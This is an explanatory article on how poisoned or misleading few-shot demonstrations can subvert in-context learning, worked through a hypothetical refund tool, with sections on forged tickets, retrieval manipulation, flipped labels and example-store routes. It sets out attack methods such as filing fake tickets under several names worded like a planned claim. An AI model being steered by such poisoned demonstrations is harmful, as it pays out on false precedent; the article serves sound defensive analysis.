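# Security assumptions behind in-context learning in deployed systems

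## In-context learning and what it assumes about its examples

A language model does in-context learning when it picks up a task from examples in its prompt, which is the text it receives. Its weights, the numbers set during training, do not change. Because a language model continues text, a developer who wants film reviews sorted into positive and negative can write out a few reviews with the right verdict after each, add a new review at the end, and let the model fill in the verdict. Each completed input-output pair in the prompt is called a demonstration, or simply an example, and a prompt with a few of them followed by a new case is called a few-shot prompt.

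In-context learning became widely known with OpenAI's GPT-3. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) typically gave the model between 10 and 100 demonstrations, as many as its prompt could hold. On a set of trivia questions, GPT-3 scored 64.3% with an instruction alone, 68.0% with one demonstration and 71.2% with several. Fine-tuning, the older method, changes the model's weights and usually needs thousands of labelled examples or more. The textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) classes in-context learning as learning that occurs during inference. Most of the security problems arise because this learning happens while the model is in use.

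He, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Data Poisoning for In-context Learning*, write the demonstrations as S = [(x₁, y₁), …, (xₖ, yₖ)] and the prediction for a new query x as

ŷ = f([S, x])

where f is the model and the brackets mean that the texts stand one after another in the prompt. Since f stays fixed, whatever the examples have taught the model about the task sits in S, and a different S can draw a different answer to the same x. This happens with no attacker in sight. Liu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *What Makes Good In-Context Examples for GPT-3?*, tried five random sets of examples on one sentiment task, and accuracy ranged from 86.9% to 95.8%.

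### A refund tool

Suppose an online shop that sells kitchen appliances refunds unwanted goods for 30 days after delivery and faulty ones for a year, but its staff also make unwritten exceptions. Because of those exceptions, the developer of its refund tool leaves the rule out of the prompt and relies on past cases to convey it. The tool picks its demonstrations from an example store, which here holds the shop's resolved tickets, each with the customer's message and the outcome (refund or no refund). When a new ticket arrives, software finds the four resolved tickets with the most similar wording, pastes them into the prompt with their outcomes, and adds the new message at the end. The model then writes the outcome, f([S, x]), where S is the four resolved tickets and x is the new one, and this output determines whether the shop pays a refund.

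Suppose the new ticket comes from a customer who writes, 45 days after delivery, that her kettle works but she no longer wants it. The right answer is no refund.

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) fetches stored text that resembles the request and adds it to the prompt. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (Lewis, Perez and colleagues, 2020) introduced it with a system that answered questions from Wikipedia, split into 21 million passages of 100 words. The model consulted those passages for information. The refund tool uses the same method for an importantly different purpose, to fetch examples of behaviour for the model to copy.

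### Instructions, documents and demonstrations

Text in a prompt can serve at least three purposes. "Refuse refunds on unwanted goods after 30 days" is an instruction, which the model should obey. A courier's delivery record is a document, which the model should consult for facts. A resolved ticket with its outcome is a demonstration, which the model should imitate. The model receives all three as one run of text. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, traces many of the security flaws in language-model applications to the lack of separate channels for data and instructions.

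Some models clearly respond differently to the same text depending on whether it is presented as a document or a demonstration. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Content Is Not Enough*, tested this with sets of eight reckless answers about money or extreme sports. They presented the answers either as replies to a user's questions, with an open slot for the next answer, or word for word as excerpts to consult. They then asked Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro 64 questions, many of them on unrelated topics, and had a second model judge the replies. With the financial answers as demonstrations, 30.6% of replies were misaligned (roughly, harmful or reckless), compared with 0.6% when the same answers were documents. For sports, the figures were 32.3% and 0.8%. In a separate run, adding a request to continue in the style of the documents raised the rate from zero to 68.0%.

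The gap also appeared in Grok 4.1, though it was smaller, and the team found none in GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 or Qwen3.5. The experiment measured how far a bad attitude spreads to other questions, whereas the concern with the refund tool is that the model will copy a wrong outcome on the same task. The results therefore show that the same words can have different effects in different roles, but they don't measure the risk to the shop.

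### Four assumptions

A system that learns from examples in this way relies on four assumptions about them. These are easy to confuse, so it helps to consider cases where only one fails.

In-context learning assumes that its examples are honest. In the formal set-up of He and colleagues, every stored pair comes from the true distribution of the task. For the shop, that means each ticket describes a real case and the outcome the shop actually reached. Suppose a support agent, through malice or a slip, records "refund" for a 45-day-old unwanted toaster when the shop refused the refund. The agent is authorised to close tickets, and the ticket is relevant and stands alone, but it is false, so a quarter of the model's guidance on the kettle is now wrong. The inputs must be honest as well as the outcomes. He and colleagues report a 10% fall in accuracy on GPT-4 after making small changes to the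 wording of the example inputs, even though they left every label correct.

The examples are independent of one another. *ICLShield* (2025), a paper on attacks that plant hidden triggers in demonstrations, writes the assumption out. If θ stands for the task that the model infers, then

P(θ | S) ∝ P(θ) × P(y₁ | x₁, θ) × … × P(yₖ | xₖ, θ)

and the multiplication is legitimate only if each example arose separately, given the task. Suppose a customer ordered four kettles, opened a ticket for each, and got a late refund on all of them because a manager made one goodwill decision after a courier strike. All four tickets are true. Say that a late refund is three times as probable under a lax refund rule as under the strict one. Four separate decisions would then favour the lax rule by 3⁴, or 81 to 1. One decision favours it by 3 to 1, but the formula multiplies regardless. Whether real models compute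 anything like this product is a matter of dispute. Still, the prompt shows four tickets, and nothing in it marks them as a single decision.

Selecting examples by similarity assumes that closeness to the query is reason enough to include one. The practice grew out of work by Liu and colleagues, who gave GPT-3 either the ten stored examples closest to each question or the ten farthest away. On 100 questions, GPT-3 scored 46.0% with the closest examples and 31.0% with the farthest. Their method converts texts to vectors, ranks the stored examples by closeness alone, and sends the top few to the model along with their labels. For the request to refund a working kettle, it may well return four tickets that mention kettles, six or seven weeks and money back, all about faulty kettles that the shop rightly refunded. The tool would then refund the working kettle, even though nobody had lied or exceeded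 their authority.

Examples with similar wording can have different outcomes. On film reviews, Liu and colleagues found that a majority vote among the labels of the nearest examples was right 50.2% of the time, about the same as chance, when a general-purpose encoder (the program that makes the vectors) was used to find them. An encoder tuned on sentiment raised the vote's accuracy to 92.5%. GPT-3 reached 92% with examples from the untuned encoder, but it could presumably recognise a favourable review without any examples. No model learns one shop's refund habits in training, so the refund tool depends much more on the examples it retrieves. Similarity search still has this problem. *Structured Semantic Information Helps Retrieve Better Examples for In-Context Learning* (2026) reports that when the task was to find relations between named things, a common similarity method often retrieved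 sentences that shared the topic but not the relation.

The customer writes x, and x determines which tickets enter S. A customer can therefore influence which precedents the model sees without touching the example store, by wording the request like the cases that ended in refunds.

The design assumes that anyone who can write examples is entitled to shape the tool's behaviour. Suppose the store also takes in tickets from a reseller who allows returns for 90 days. The reseller's staff record their own decisions truthfully, each case is separate, and a ticket about an unwanted 45-day-old kettle is about as relevant as a precedent can be. The tool learns a 90-day rule from four such tickets. The store only let the reseller file tickets, but in this design that also gives the reseller authority over the store's refunds. Fact-checking the tickets would not reveal the problem, because they are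 all accurate.

A real attacker would seldom break just one of these assumptions. A customer would break all four by getting several fake tickets into the store under different names, each worded like the claim he plans to make later.

### Stating the threat and counting successes

A threat model specifies what an attacker can read, write and know, and what the attacker wants. Safety claims mean little without one. In He and colleagues, the attacker can alter part of the example collection but does not know which model the victim runs, how the prompt lays out its examples or what the test questions will be, and wants to lower accuracy overall. In *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration* (2026), the attacker can only converse with the model, cannot see its internals, and wants it to produce harmful text. For the refund tool, a sensible starting point is a customer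 who can file tickets, cannot edit outcomes, sees only the replies to his own messages, and wants refunds on a particular type of late claim.

That last clause calls for a different measure, attack success rate, which is the share of targeted cases in which the attacker gets the intended output. If the customer wants refunds on 50 late claims and the tool grants 40, the rate is 80%. The shop can tell from a loss of accuracy, such as the 10% on GPT-4, that decisions got worse, but not whether anyone profited. Success rates can also mislead. If the tool would have granted 10 of those 50 claims anyway, the attack added only 30 refunds. The rate also depends on which claims are counted. Suppose the attack succeeds in 80% of prompts that contain the poisoned example (one that an attacker wrote or altered to change later outputs). If the example reaches only half the prompts and the attack fails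 everywhere else, the rate over all targeted claims is 40%.

### Poisoned training data and poisoned examples

In most of the security literature, "poisoning" means interfering with a model's training. The glossary in Vassilev and colleagues limits the word to the training stage and defines data poisoning as control over part of the training data. Such an attacker has to plant material before it is collected for a training run, and then wait. Later rounds of fine-tuning give the attacker another chance, but only until the next release. The planted text is also mixed with far more text from other sources. Vassilev and colleagues cite an estimate of 11 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) for one large model. Even so, they add that an attacker may need to control only a relatively small portion of the data.

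An attacker who poisons examples can add a ticket long after the model's release and affect the next request that resembles it, without any retraining. The ticket is barely diluted, because it makes up a quarter of what the refund tool shows the model. As Lewis and colleagues noted, RAG's replaceable store is an advantage because an operator can update the system's information without retraining it, but an attacker with write access can do the same. The store also makes cleanup easier for the shop. Deleting a bad ticket keeps it out of the next prompt, provided someone knows which ticket to delete, whereas a fault in the weights may require retraining.

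The same contrast appears outside text. *Robust In-Context Reinforcement Learning Under Reward Poisoning Attacks* (2025) studies agents that learn by trial and error from a record of past actions and rewards in their context. An attacker who corrupts the rewards at test time targets this in-context learning without changing the trained weights.

### Why a hostile demonstration is not a prompt injection

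Indirect prompt injection means hiding instructions in material that a model reads while doing a task for someone else. In the refund tool, it would be a line in a customer's message telling the model to approve the claim. Vassilev and colleagues use the term more broadly, for any prompt injection that works through outside resources. They include the poisoning of RAG stores, so a hostile demonstration might also count. The narrower sense is more useful here because the countermeasures they list include filtering instructions out of third-party text and telling the model to ignore any that remain.

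Such measures don't work on a poisoned ticket, which might consist of a polite message about an unwanted toaster, sent 60 days after delivery, and the word "refund". The ticket contains no order to filter out. Telling the model to disregard it would defeat the tool, because the developer put resolved tickets in the prompt so that the model would follow them. Unlike a model that obeys an injection, a model that follows a poisoned demonstration is using the text as the developer wanted, but the ticket is the wrong one.

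The developer could tell the model to treat the tickets as documents rather than demonstrations, and Liu and colleagues tried something close to this. Their attacks had produced misaligned replies at rates between 40.0% and 56.2%. When a system message (the developer's standing instruction) marked the hostile block as untrusted evidence, the count fell to zero out of 105 in all four conditions, and the model could still use facts from the block. They did not test this defence against attacks optimised to defeat it. The approach seems worthwhile for a tool that looks up delivery dates, but this is much less clear for refunds, where the developer wants the model to learn from the outcomes in the tickets. The model may still infer the lax rule if it treats four late refunds as evidence of what the shop does, but if it sets them aside, it has no refund rule to apply.

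## Why a model follows the examples it is given

Researchers have two main accounts of how a model with fixed weights can pick up a task from its prompt. On the Bayesian account, the model infers which task the examples probably came from and answers accordingly. On the gradient-step account, its layers do something like a brief round of training on the examples as they process the prompt. The two accounts may be compatible, and it isn't clear that either is true of a large commercial model. But both are simple enough to work through by hand, and neither calculation takes into account who wrote the examples.

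### Inferring the task

Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, start from the text on which models train. A document usually keeps to one theme. A biography, for instance, tends to move from a name to a nationality to an occupation, and a model can't predict the next word well unless it picks up that pattern. Suppose a prompt lists Albert Einstein as German and Mahatma Gandhi as Indian, then breaks off after Marie Curie's name. The same skill leads the model to the pattern of name and nationality, and so to "Polish". With θ again standing for the task, the formula is

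P(y | S, x) = Σ P(y | x, θ) × P(θ | S)

where the sum runs over all the tasks the model might consider. P(θ | S) is the probability of a task given the examples, which comes from the product formula in the previous section. P(y | x, θ) is the probability of each answer if that task is the right one.

Xie and colleagues proved that the weight given to every wrong task shrinks exponentially as examples accumulate, provided each example reveals more about the task than the abrupt transitions between unrelated examples obscure. *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach* (2026) reports this pattern in a small test where the hidden task was addition, subtraction or multiplication with numbers that wrap round at 17. Five transformers (the type of network behind most language models) learned to identify the task, and the evidence for the right one grew in proportion to the number of examples.

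The proof relies on a trust assumption that every example in the prompt comes independently from one shared task. A prompt with three genuine refund tickets and a forged one violates this assumption. The formula still produces an answer because it treats the forged ticket as another sample of how the shop decides refunds.

### Two flipped examples

Suppose a film-review classifier has only two possible tasks. The normal labelling marks praise as positive, and the flipped labelling marks it as negative. The normal labelling was far more common in the model's training, so suppose the prior odds are 99 to 1 in its favour. Suppose also that a glowing review is marked "negative" with probability 0.99 under the flipped labelling and 0.01 under the normal one.

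Each such example multiplies the odds for the flipped task by 0.99 / 0.01, or 99. One example makes the odds even, and a second makes them 99 to 1 in favor of the flipped task, the reverse of the prior.

This arithmetic treats a flipped label purely as evidence about the task, but there is another possible explanation, which is that somebody hostile wrote it. Imagine a reader who allows a 20% chance that any given example is hostile, and who assumes that a hostile example would be certain to show this label. For that reader, each example carries a weight of

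(0.8 × 0.99 + 0.2) / (0.8 × 0.01 + 0.2) = 0.992 / 0.208 ≈ 4.8

Two examples now multiply the odds by about 23, which isn't enough to overcome 99. Three multiply them by about 108, which just is.

That reader still judges each example separately, as if a forger might have written the first one and an honest person the second. If all the examples come from one source, it makes more sense to suppose that they are honest or hostile together. The combined weight of n flipped examples is then

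(0.8 × 0.99ⁿ + 0.2) / (0.8 × 0.01ⁿ + 0.2)

The numerator can't exceed 1 and the denominator can't fall below 0.2, so the weight can't exceed 5, however many examples the source supplies.

| Flipped examples | Odds if the reader trusts every example | Odds if the reader doubts each example separately | Odds if the reader doubts the source as a whole |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | even | 21:1 for normal | 21:1 for normal |
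| 2 | 99:1 for flipped | 4:1 for normal | 20:1 for normal |
| 3 | 9,801:1 for flipped | 1.1:1 for flipped | 20:1 for normal |
| 4 | 970,299:1 for flipped | 5:1 for flipped | 20:1 for normal |

A reader who doubts the source as a whole could never learn from that source alone that the film site had reversed its labels, even if it really had. The limit of 5 also applies to each source separately. An attacker with three accounts that look unrelated gets a weight of about 4.8 from each, for a combined weight of 108 again, so this kind of doubt depends on accurate records of who wrote what.

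A strong prior also protects the film classifier. The refund tool has no comparable knowledge of the shop's habits, so its prior odds might be close to even. With the same likelihoods, one forged ticket would then move the odds to 99 to 1 in the attacker's favour for the trusting reader, and to nearly 5 to 1 even for the reader who doubts the source as a whole.

### How closely real models fit the formula

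*Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning* (Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues, 2024) turns the Bayesian account into a curve that predicts a model's behaviour from the number of examples, and fits it to models with between 1 billion and 405 billion weights. The paper also compares the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, with the version Meta trained further for use as an assistant. By that fit, the further training lowered the prior probability of harmful behaviour but did not make the behaviour harder to learn from examples. In the film-review case, a comparable change would raise the prior odds a hundredfold, to 9,900 to 1, and the attacker would then need three examples instead of two.

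A Bayesian formula's good fit to in-context learning curves is weak evidence that models do Bayesian inference. On small models trained on artificial text, Arora and colleagues found that three rival formulas fitted the curves about as well as the Bayesian one. The Bayesian formula was more accurate than the others at predicting the rest of a curve from its first 5%.

The strongest recent support comes from Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*. They showed chat models up to 128 yes-or-no questions, answered as someone with a particular outlook or personality (narcissistic, say) would answer them, and measured how likely the model was to answer the next question in character. The main results are for Llama-3.1-8B, and they also tested two other models of about the same size. Leaving aside the part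 of the experiment that altered the model's internal activity directly, their formula is

log odds = b + γ × N^(1−α)

where b is the model's starting position, N is the number of examples, γ is the strength of an example and α is a discount. When α is zero, every example counts equally, as in the film-review case. The models showed a positive discount, so later examples added less than earlier ones. If α were 0.5, for instance, an attacker would need four times as many examples to double the evidence. Predictions for held-back data correlated with the models' actual probabilities at 0.98, although the formula describes average behaviour and only handles a choice between two alternatives.

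Because the formula gives log odds, the model's answers barely change at first and then switch over a fairly short range of N. A developer who adds a few bad examples, sees no effect and concludes that the model is robust may have stopped just before the answers would switch. The discount also depends only on the number of examples, not on their source. It slows the growth of the evidence but doesn't limit the total, unlike the limit of 5 for a reader who doubts the whole source.

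Real models also depart from the formula in a way that could help an attacker. The formula is a product, so the order of the examples shouldn't matter. Kossen, Gal and Rainforth (2023), in *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning*, gave models from the Llama and Falcon families equal numbers of normal and flipped examples, with the normal ones first, the flipped ones first, or the two alternating. The models' predictions favoured whichever labelling had appeared most recently. If the shop's software places the closest match last, next to the new ticket, a customer who words a fake ticket like his planned claim would get it into the prompt and also into a more influential position.

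### A training step inside the prompt

The gradient-step account treats the examples as a tiny training set. Suppose the task is to predict a number y from a number x with the rule y = w·x, starting from w = 0. The error over n examples is (1/2n) × Σ (yᵢ − w·xᵢ)². Gradient descent, the standard method for training a network, changes w in the direction that reduces this error fastest. One step of size 1 gives

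w = (1/n) × Σ yᵢ·xᵢ

Attention, the operation by which a transformer combines information from different parts of its prompt, can compute a sum like this without changing the model's weights. In 2022 Johannes von Oswald and colleagues worked out weights that make a simplified transformer do this, and found that training such a model produced nearly the same weights.

Suppose there are four examples, each with x = 1 and y = 2. The sum is 8, so w = 2, and the prediction at x = 1 is 2, which is correct. If an attacker changes one y to −18, the sum becomes 2 + 2 + 2 − 18 = −12, so w = −3, and the prediction is −3.

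The attacker can get any prediction t by setting his label to 4t − 6. A longer prompt only means he needs a more extreme label. With 40 examples, he would need −198 to get the same −3. Each label affects the prediction in proportion to its size, and the calculation has no step that checks for outliers. The median of the four labels would have stayed at 2, and voting defences build on a similar idea.

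*Understanding In-Context Learning of Linear Models in Transformers Through an Adversarial Lens* (Anwar, von Oswald and colleagues, 2024) proves that an attacker can force a linear transformer, a single-layer model with a simplified form of attention, to make any prediction by replacing any one of its examples. The attacker can alter just the label or just the input and leave the other ordinary, so a check on only one of them would miss attacks made through the other. Ordinary least squares, the textbook way to fit a line, has a similar weakness, so the problem isn't unique to transformers.

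### Attacks on trained transformers

Anwar and colleagues then trained larger transformers, built like OpenAI's GPT-2, on the same kind of number problem with 40 examples per prompt. Using full access to the model's internals, they searched for damaging changes to the prompt. Changing one input was enough to bring the prediction very close to the attacker's target. When they attacked labels instead, they generally had to change several examples, unlike in the linear model.

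Adding layers did not consistently help. Longer prompts helped when the attacker controlled a fixed number of examples, but not when he controlled a fixed share. For an example store, this suggests that showing the model eight tickets instead of four helps only if the attacker can't also double the number of his tickets among the matches.

Adversarial training, which means training a model on prompts that already contain attacks, worked better than Anwar and colleagues expected. Models trained against three hostile examples also resisted seven. The training worked about equally well from the start or as later fine-tuning. Training against hostile labels moderately reduced accuracy on clean prompts, while training against hostile inputs reduced it very little. Anwar and colleagues urge caution about this result because the task was so simple.

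They also found evidence against the gradient-step account. Attacks designed for a model that takes one gradient step caused large errors in the GPT-2-style models, but did not push their predictions towards the attacker's target. If those models really took one gradient step, the attacks should have hit the target. Attacks also transferred poorly between the larger models, even when these differed only in the random seed used in training. This makes it harder for an attacker to develop an attack on a substitute model. It also means that nobody can infer one model's vulnerability from tests on another with the same design.

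### True examples that mislead

*On the Robustness of Transformers against Context Hijacking for Linear Classification* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) studies an attacker who writes only true statements, rather than the false ones used in the attacks described so far. GPT-2 correctly completes a sentence about Rafael Nadal's best sport with "tennis". If the prompt first repeats enough times that Nadal is not good at basketball, the answer changes to "basketball". This took two repetitions with the small version of GPT-2, eight with the medium version and eleven with the large one.

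One theory models each layer as a gradient step. The hostile examples are correct, but they lie very close to the boundary between two answers, on the opposite side from the query. The prediction then depends on the relative influence of the model's training and the repeated examples. Deeper models do better because they take more and finer steps, which the hostile examples disturb less.

This seems to conflict with the finding of Anwar and colleagues that depth didn't help, but the attackers differ. Their attacker can write any number, while this one can only repeat a true example close to the line. It's quite possible that depth protects only against the weaker attacker.

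The GPT-2 result may also have a simpler explanation. A small model that has just processed the word "basketball" eleven times may be more likely to produce it again, without any inference about sport. Jiang and colleagues, who described the effect in 2024, attributed it to associative memory rather than learning from examples. Still, the theory describes a realistic problem for the shop. Four honest refunds on day 29 are all correct under the 30-day rule, so a fact-checker would approve them, but they are also very close to a claim made on day 32.

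### Flipped labels in real models

*Larger Language Models Do In-Context Learning Differently* (2023) tested the film-review case on real language models. It gave them 16 examples of each label, flipped anywhere from none to all of the labels, and scored the answers against the true labels. A model that ignores the examples should keep its accuracy, one that guesses should score about 50%, and one that follows the flipped labels perfectly should score close to zero.

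When every label was flipped, the accuracy of text-davinci-002, an OpenAI model of the time, fell from 90.3% to 22.5%. Accuracy fell as low as 31% for Google's PaLM and barely changed for small models. The team concluded that the ability to override prior beliefs emerges as models get larger, which would mean more capable models are easier to mislead in this way.

The evidence on size only partly supports that conclusion. The largest GPT-3 model has 175 billion weights, yet its performance fell only to the level of guessing. Lu and colleagues counted it as a small model because it behaved like one, which makes the argument a little circular. *Why Larger Language Models Do In-context Learning Differently?* (Shi, Wei and colleagues, 2024) offers a theoretical reason for the pattern. In its simplified models, a small network has room for only the most important features of the data, while a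 large one also has room for minor ones and so picks up more of the noise in its examples. The paper's tests on Llama models agreed with this, though it describes those results as preliminary.

Training matters as well as size. Flan-PaLM is a version of PaLM that Google fine-tuned to follow written instructions, and it never did worse than guessing, even with every label flipped. In *Symbol Tuning Improves In-Context Learning in Language Models*, Wei, Hou and colleagues (2023) further trained Flan-PaLM on examples whose labels were arbitrary symbols, such as "foo" and "bar", so that it could work out the task only from the examples. Its success at following flipped labels rose by 26.5 percentage points in the smallest version and by 34.0 in the largest, but its average was still not significantly better than guessing.

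Wei and colleagues present this as an improvement, and it is one for a developer with an unusual labelling scheme. But training that makes a model better at learning the shop's odd exceptions from its tickets would probably also make it better at learning an attacker's.

Kossen and colleagues dispute both parts of the claim about size. They examined the probabilities behind the answers as well as the answers, and found that small models shifted in response to flipped labels. Large models partly learned the flipped labels but predicted them less confidently than normal ones, and the gap had stopped closing by the time the prompt was full. Telling the models about the flip helped only at first. They concluded that examples can't fully erase what a model learned in training. They did not test models trained on human feedback, as most chat assistants are.

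This is only partly reassuring. An attacker who wants a refund only needs "refund" to be the most probable answer, whether its probability is 60% or 99%. The same study also suggests that the refund tool lacks the film classifier's protection. When Kossen and colleagues replaced the labels with "A" and "B", which the models had no prior preference between, the models learned either assignment equally easily, and faster than they learned flipped labels. Nearly all of the models could also learn to tell which of two researchers had written a private message, although they could not have known this from training.

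More recent tests have mostly used small open models. *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (Krishna Kumar, 2025) tested eight, with 1 billion to 12 billion weights. On film reviews, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored 90.4% with no examples and 47.4% after eight examples with flipped labels, when 52.6% of its answers followed the flipped labels. A single flipped example lowered scores on sentiment tasks by only 5 to 10 points. The paper's subtitle says that small models "cannot flip their labels". But its main measure counts answers that match both the true label and the flipped one, which is impossible, so the measure is always zero.

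The result looks different from an attacker's side, because eight examples produced about half of the answers he wanted on a task where the model initially favored the correct answers strongly. Bigelow and colleagues used the same Llama model and found that their curve also described a sentiment task with rearranged labels. On that curve, a rate of 52.6% falls roughly where the switch is steepest, so Krishna Kumar may have stopped halfway through the switch. *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) also suggests that small models don't face a fixed limit. It reports that every model tested, including two with only 1.2 and 1.3 billion weights, could learn flipped labels on tasks that involved understanding a text.

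On Krishna Kumar's other tasks, losing accuracy and adopting the flipped labels did not always go together. On news topics, eight flipped examples cut accuracy from 76.0% to 43.9%, but only 20.8% of answers matched the flipped labels. On a test of whether two questions mean the same thing, flipped examples raised accuracy from 40.6% to 71.6%. The model had started out worse than chance, and it presumably learned something about the kind of question from the examples even though their labels were wrong. A model with a weak prior therefore won't necessarily copy the labels it is given.

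There appears to be no published flipped-label test of the leading models of 2026. The nearest evidence is a test by Liu, Wang and colleagues, in which reckless examples swayed Gemini 3.1 Pro but not GPT-5.5 or Claude Opus 4.8. Although that test measured something else, it suggests that models of similar capability can differ greatly in how readily they adopt the pattern of their examples. The 2023 finding about size is therefore a poor basis for predicting how any current model will behave.

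### How far the toy results carry over

The single-example attack on the linear transformer depends on the attacker's freedom to write −18, but the refund tool has only two labels, "refund" and "no refund". If these count as +1 and −1 and the four tickets have equal weight, one forged refund among three honest refusals produces an average of −0.5, which is still a refusal. Two forged tickets produce a tie, so the attacker needs three. He may do better by changing the inputs, since attention gives some examples more weight than others, but ordinary sentences give him less control than a free choice of numbers. The attackers in these experiments could also see inside the model, which a customer can't do.

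Deployed models also receive information that neither account includes. The shop could write its refund rule into the prompt as an instruction, which on the Bayesian account would strengthen the prior, though how much this would help is uncertain. *Is a Description Worth a Thousand Demonstrations?* (2026) studies how models combine task descriptions with examples, and cautions that its results on artificial tasks don't establish that models will reliably follow instructions in applications with real consequences. Current models can also respond to a statement about trust, such as the system message that Liu, Wang and colleagues used to mark hostile text as untrusted. A model that computed only the product formula or the gradient step would not have used that message.

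The odds of 99 to 1 and the limit of 5 are therefore illustrations, not estimates of the risk to a particular system. However, the same factors seem to raise the risk in real systems. An attacker needs fewer examples when the model has a weak prior about the task, when the attacker's examples fill a larger share of the prompt, and when the system counts several examples from one source as separate evidence. The refund tool is vulnerable on all three counts. The shop could get a better estimate for its own model by adding wrong tickets to a test copy of the store, a few at a time, and counting how many late claims the tool approves at each step.

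## Who can put examples into a deployed system

The shop can add wrong tickets to a test copy of its store at any time. An outsider has to get a wrong ticket through six steps to reach the live model: someone writes the ticket, the system admits it to the store, software indexes it, a search selects it, a template formats it, and the model reads it.

### From a customer's message to the prompt

Suppose a customer asks for a refund on a toaster, and a support agent closes the ticket with "refund". The tool then copies the message and the outcome into its example store. This crosses a trust boundary, a point where content from one party enters a part of the system that another party relies on. The agent could doubt the customer's claim, but once it is stored with the outcome, the two together serve as a precedent for later tickets. The agent was only deciding whether to refund one toaster,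 and may not know that the store exists.

*Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Mu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes two steps that usually surround the similarity search. Software splits long documents into chunks before the search, and a second model reranks the closest chunks more precisely afterwards. Neither the search nor these two steps take into account who wrote a document.

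The chosen tickets must then be added to a prompt. LangChain, which makes software for building language-model applications, describes this step in *How to use few shot examples in chat models*. A selector picks and orders the examples for each input, and a template turns each example into one or more chat messages. If the template presents the customer's text as a user message and the outcome as the assistant's reply, the outcome in a forged ticket appears in the prompt as one of the model's own past answers.

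According to Mu and colleagues, a poisoned text must resemble the target query closely enough for the retriever to return it, and it must be misleading enough to change the answer. An attacker who targets other people's questions has to guess the wording. A customer who plans to file the later claim himself can write both the poisoned text and the claim, so he should find it much easier to make them similar enough.

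### Five entries among 10,000

Suppose the store holds 10,000 tickets and five of them, or 0.05%, are hostile. The tool picks the four tickets closest to the new claim as its examples, so if the hostile tickets are the closest, they fill all four places. If the tool picked at random instead, the chance of even one hostile ticket in a given prompt would be about 0.2%, and the chance of four would be about one in 83 trillion.

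What limits the attacker is the number of honest tickets that are even closer to the claim. With m hostile tickets, k places in the prompt and h closer honest tickets (where h is at most k), the hostile share of the prompt is

min(m, k − h) / k

One honest ticket that matches the query more closely would reduce the hostile share of the prompt's four tickets from 100% to 75%, and two would reduce it to 50%. In the previous section's vote, where all four tickets had equal weight, the attacker needed three, so two honest tickets about unwanted kettles returned late would have produced a tie. Adding 10,000 honest tickets about blenders and missing parcels would halve the hostile share of the store, to 0.025%, but would not change this prompt.

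The same concentration makes the attack hard to notice. If 20 of the shop's next 10,000 requests resemble the hostile tickets, the hostile tickets fill 80 of the 40,000 example slots across all prompts, or 0.2%. The tool's overall accuracy would barely change even if it got all 20 requests wrong.

### Five routes

Examples can reach a prompt by routes other than similarity search. The routes differ in who can add examples, who reviews them, how long they last and whose requests they affect. The table shows typical arrangements, and a particular company's may well be better or worse.

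| Route | Who can write | Who reviews | How long an entry lasts | Whose requests it affects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The developer writes examples into the prompt | Developers, and anyone whose text they copy | Whoever approves changes to the prompt | Until the next change | Everyone's |
| Software selects examples from a store | Customers write the inputs and staff the outcomes | Often only the person who closed the case | Until someone deletes it | Anyone whose request resembles it |
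| RAG documents contain worked answers | Anyone who can edit an indexed page | The page's owner, if anyone | Until the page and the index both change | Anyone whose question retrieves it |
| Users or staff correct or rate outputs | Anyone who can give feedback | Often nobody before reuse | Until someone removes it | Everyone served from the same store |
| The developer imports a shared collection | The collection's contributors | Its maintainers, and perhaps the importer | Until the importer deletes it | Users of every system that imports it |

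Of all the examples a model sees, those the developer writes into the prompt can be changed by the fewest people. An attacker would normally need access to the system's code, unless the developer happened to choose the attacker's support ticket as a typical case. But every request includes these examples, so a mistake in one reaches every customer.

A store gives outsiders a regular way to get examples into the system. In 2024, LangChain launched a feature that picks the most relevant examples for each user's input. It was part of LangSmith, the company's service for testing and monitoring applications. LangChain's *Dynamic few shot example selection* told developers to define an input schema (a list of the fields an entry must have), index the dataset, and search it with each incoming request. A schema would catch a ticket with a missing field, but not one with the wrong outcome. The feature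 was then still in beta, and LangSmith's current page on managing datasets does not describe it. That page does say that LangSmith can automatically generate "ground truth" examples from production traces, which are records of what a live application did. In a refund tool, those records would include whatever customers had typed.

Worked answers inside ordinary documents are easier to overlook. A help page might list sample refund questions with the right decision under each, and the shop might let its suppliers edit the page. The developer thinks of the page as reference material, but the model may imitate its examples, depending on the model and the wording of the prompt. Chunking can cause trouble even without an attacker. Suppose a staff-training page shows a wrongly approved refund beneath a warning not to copy it. If the software splits the page between the warning and the example,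 a search can return the example without the warning.

Corrections can quickly become examples in a prompt. LangChain's *How to improve your evaluator with few-shot examples* covers evaluators, which are language models that score the output of other models. When a person corrects a score, LangSmith saves the correction, along with any explanation the person wrote, and inserts it as an example into the evaluator's later prompts. The correction may take a minute or two to appear there. Staff can inspect and edit the saved corrections, but the guide describes no approval step before reuse.

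The evaluator uses five examples by default and chooses them at random if there are more. Random choice stops an attacker from targeting a particular case, but a set of corrections may be small enough that hostile examples still appear often. If five of 20 corrections are hostile, a prompt has an 81% chance of including at least one. If the set has five or fewer, every prompt includes them all.

User ratings can distort a store of examples even when everyone is honest. LangChain's *Few-shot prompting with LangSmith datasets* recommends that developers repeatedly record live runs, filter them by user feedback or other criteria, and save the remaining runs as examples. Suppose the refund tool handles 100 late claims, wrongly paying 10 and refusing 90. Eight of the customers it paid give it a good rating, as do nine of those it refused. A store that keeps only the well-rated decisions gains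 eight refunds and nine refusals. Refunds were 10% of the tool's decisions on these claims but are 47% of the new examples.

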